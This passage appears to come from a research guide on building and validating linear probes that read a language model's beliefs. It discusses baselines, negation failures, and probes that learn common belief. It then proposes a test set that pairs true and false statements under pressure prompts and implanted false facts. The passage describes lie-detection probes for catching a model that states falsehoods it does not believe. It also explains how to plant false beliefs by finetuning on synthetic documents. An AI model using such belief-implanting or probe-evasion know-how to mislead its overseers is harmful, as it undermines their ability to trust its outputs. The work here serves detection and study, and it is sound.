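The probe probably found this knowledge in the model rather than adding it. Its world labels contain facts the model may lack, but the training and test questions don't overlap, and a few thousand weights can't store the spouses of people who aren't in its training data. A linear probe also can't work out whether a subject and an answer match, because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. The model must already have computed something that reflects the match. A nonlinear probe, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, has more capacity to compute the match itself.

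But a linear probe can learn which answers are usually right. If one record label is correct for many musicians, giving that name a higher score will improve K even when the model knows nothing about the musician. The control recommended earlier, a classifier that sees only the words, would detect this. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the standard setting, where models generate answers, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat probes on new data.

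The same paper challenges hidden knowledge more broadly. In a controlled test where models judged whether something was valid, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits alone ranked the items with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models still often answered wrong because the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" was in the wrong place, and moving it closed most of the gap.

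A misplaced cutoff can't explain the 40%, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and the probe also beat a ranking by the probability of "True". The two studies also used different tasks, and obscure spouses may be harder to judge than the items in the controlled test. But the comparison shows that a probe's advantage over a yes/no verdict can come entirely from the cutoff, so a builder should compare rankings before claiming that a model has hidden knowledge.

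*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model will choose. The first probe was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the two probes often predicted different options. The paper treats a correct prediction by the first probe as a sign that the model knows the answer, which is too generous for any single question because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

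Another control compares the probe with a predictor trained on many models' past answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which such a predictor did about as well as probes on the model itself. If that holds for a builder's questions, the probe may mostly be detecting which questions are hard for models in general.

### Truth or common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann object in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a probe may learn a correlate of truth, such as being commonly believed. This objection applies even when the world, the model's belief and its output all agree. They argue that a builder can choose examples that rule out some of these correlates, but that ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

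"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" supports a simpler version of the worry that probes learn common belief instead of truth. Its experiments trained probes for LLaMA 30b on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and tested them on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance. Performance was still poor after the training data was expanded to include the original versions of the test statements and 550 labeled negations on another topic. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would behave much like this. The results are evidence that probes can learn something close to truth instead of truth itself, but they don't show that probes learn common belief.

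Filtering by knowledge does little against this objection and may slightly strengthen it, because the facts a model knows tend to be commonly believed. The filter also keeps errors in the source that the model shares. Suppose 20 of 1,000 database entries repeat a popular mistake that the model has learned, and the model's answers match 700 entries, including these 20. The filter keeps all 20, so their share of the dataset rises from 2% to 2.9%.

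A set of popular misconceptions that the model rejects, such as "Bats are blind", would help. A knowledge filter can confirm that the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. A probe for common belief would score this statement above "Bats can see", and a probe for truth would do the reverse. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* finds a separate direction for beliefs of a past era, which is mildly encouraging, but what people believed centuries ago is a different question from what most people believe now.

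### A disagreement test set

A builder can combine these cases into one small test. Each item is a pair of statements about the same fact, one true in the world and one false, placed after the same prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which the true statement should score higher, depending on what the probe follows. The percentages come from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Case | World | Belief | Output | Common belief |
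|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted false fact, answered accordingly | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Known fact, prompt presses for a falsehood | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Implanted false fact, prompt presses for the truth | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Known fact, model slips without pressure | 100% | 100% | 0% | unclear |
| Misconception that the model rejects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The safest way to implant facts is to finetune the model on synthetic documents about plausible events, since models tend not to absorb egregious falsehoods. The builder should confirm that the model believes each fact by asking about its consequences and challenging the model's answer. A builder who can't finetune the model can instead use facts it always gets wrong in the same way, although some of those answers will be habitual guesses. Yang and Jia's method of checking an answer with separate questions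 can supply the slips, for which the probe has to read the activations right after the model's own answer.

These rows need two sets of control pairs. On ordinary known facts in the same format, the true statement should score higher nearly every time. If it doesn't, the probe has failed to transfer to the format, and the other rows mean little. On invented towns, the share should be about 50%.

About 25 facts per row are enough to distinguish 0% from 50% or 100%, since a probe with no preference would land between roughly 30% and 70%. Paraphrases of one fact count as one fact. Comparing scores within a pair also avoids threshold problems. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, moving a probe from plain text to a chat format shifted all the scores but left the direction intact.

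The outcomes call for different responses:

- A high share in the first row can't mean that the probe knows the world better than the model does. Either the model didn't adopt the false fact, or the probe reads traces of the finetuning. Scoring the same pairs on the original model helps to tell how much the implanting changed.
- A low share in the second row, with good results on ordinary facts, means that the probe follows the output. The builder can try an earlier layer or add pressured examples to the training set, then retest with kinds of pressure that the training set didn't include.
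- If the second row is high and the third is low, the probe keeps to the belief whichever way the prompt pushes. If both are high, the implanted belief may be too shallow to survive a prompt that asks for the truth.
- If the second row is high and the fourth is low, the probe probably reads what the model is committed to at that moment. It could still catch deliberate lies, but it would miss slips that the model could correct if asked again.
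- A low share in the last row points to common belief. Adding misconceptions to the training set may help, as long as the test uses different ones.

Results near 50% in a single row are harder to interpret, because the probe may follow the belief for some facts and the output for others. Plotting the share for every layer can separate belief from output, as it did for the quirky models. A builder who uses the plot to choose a layer needs a separate set of facts for the final score.
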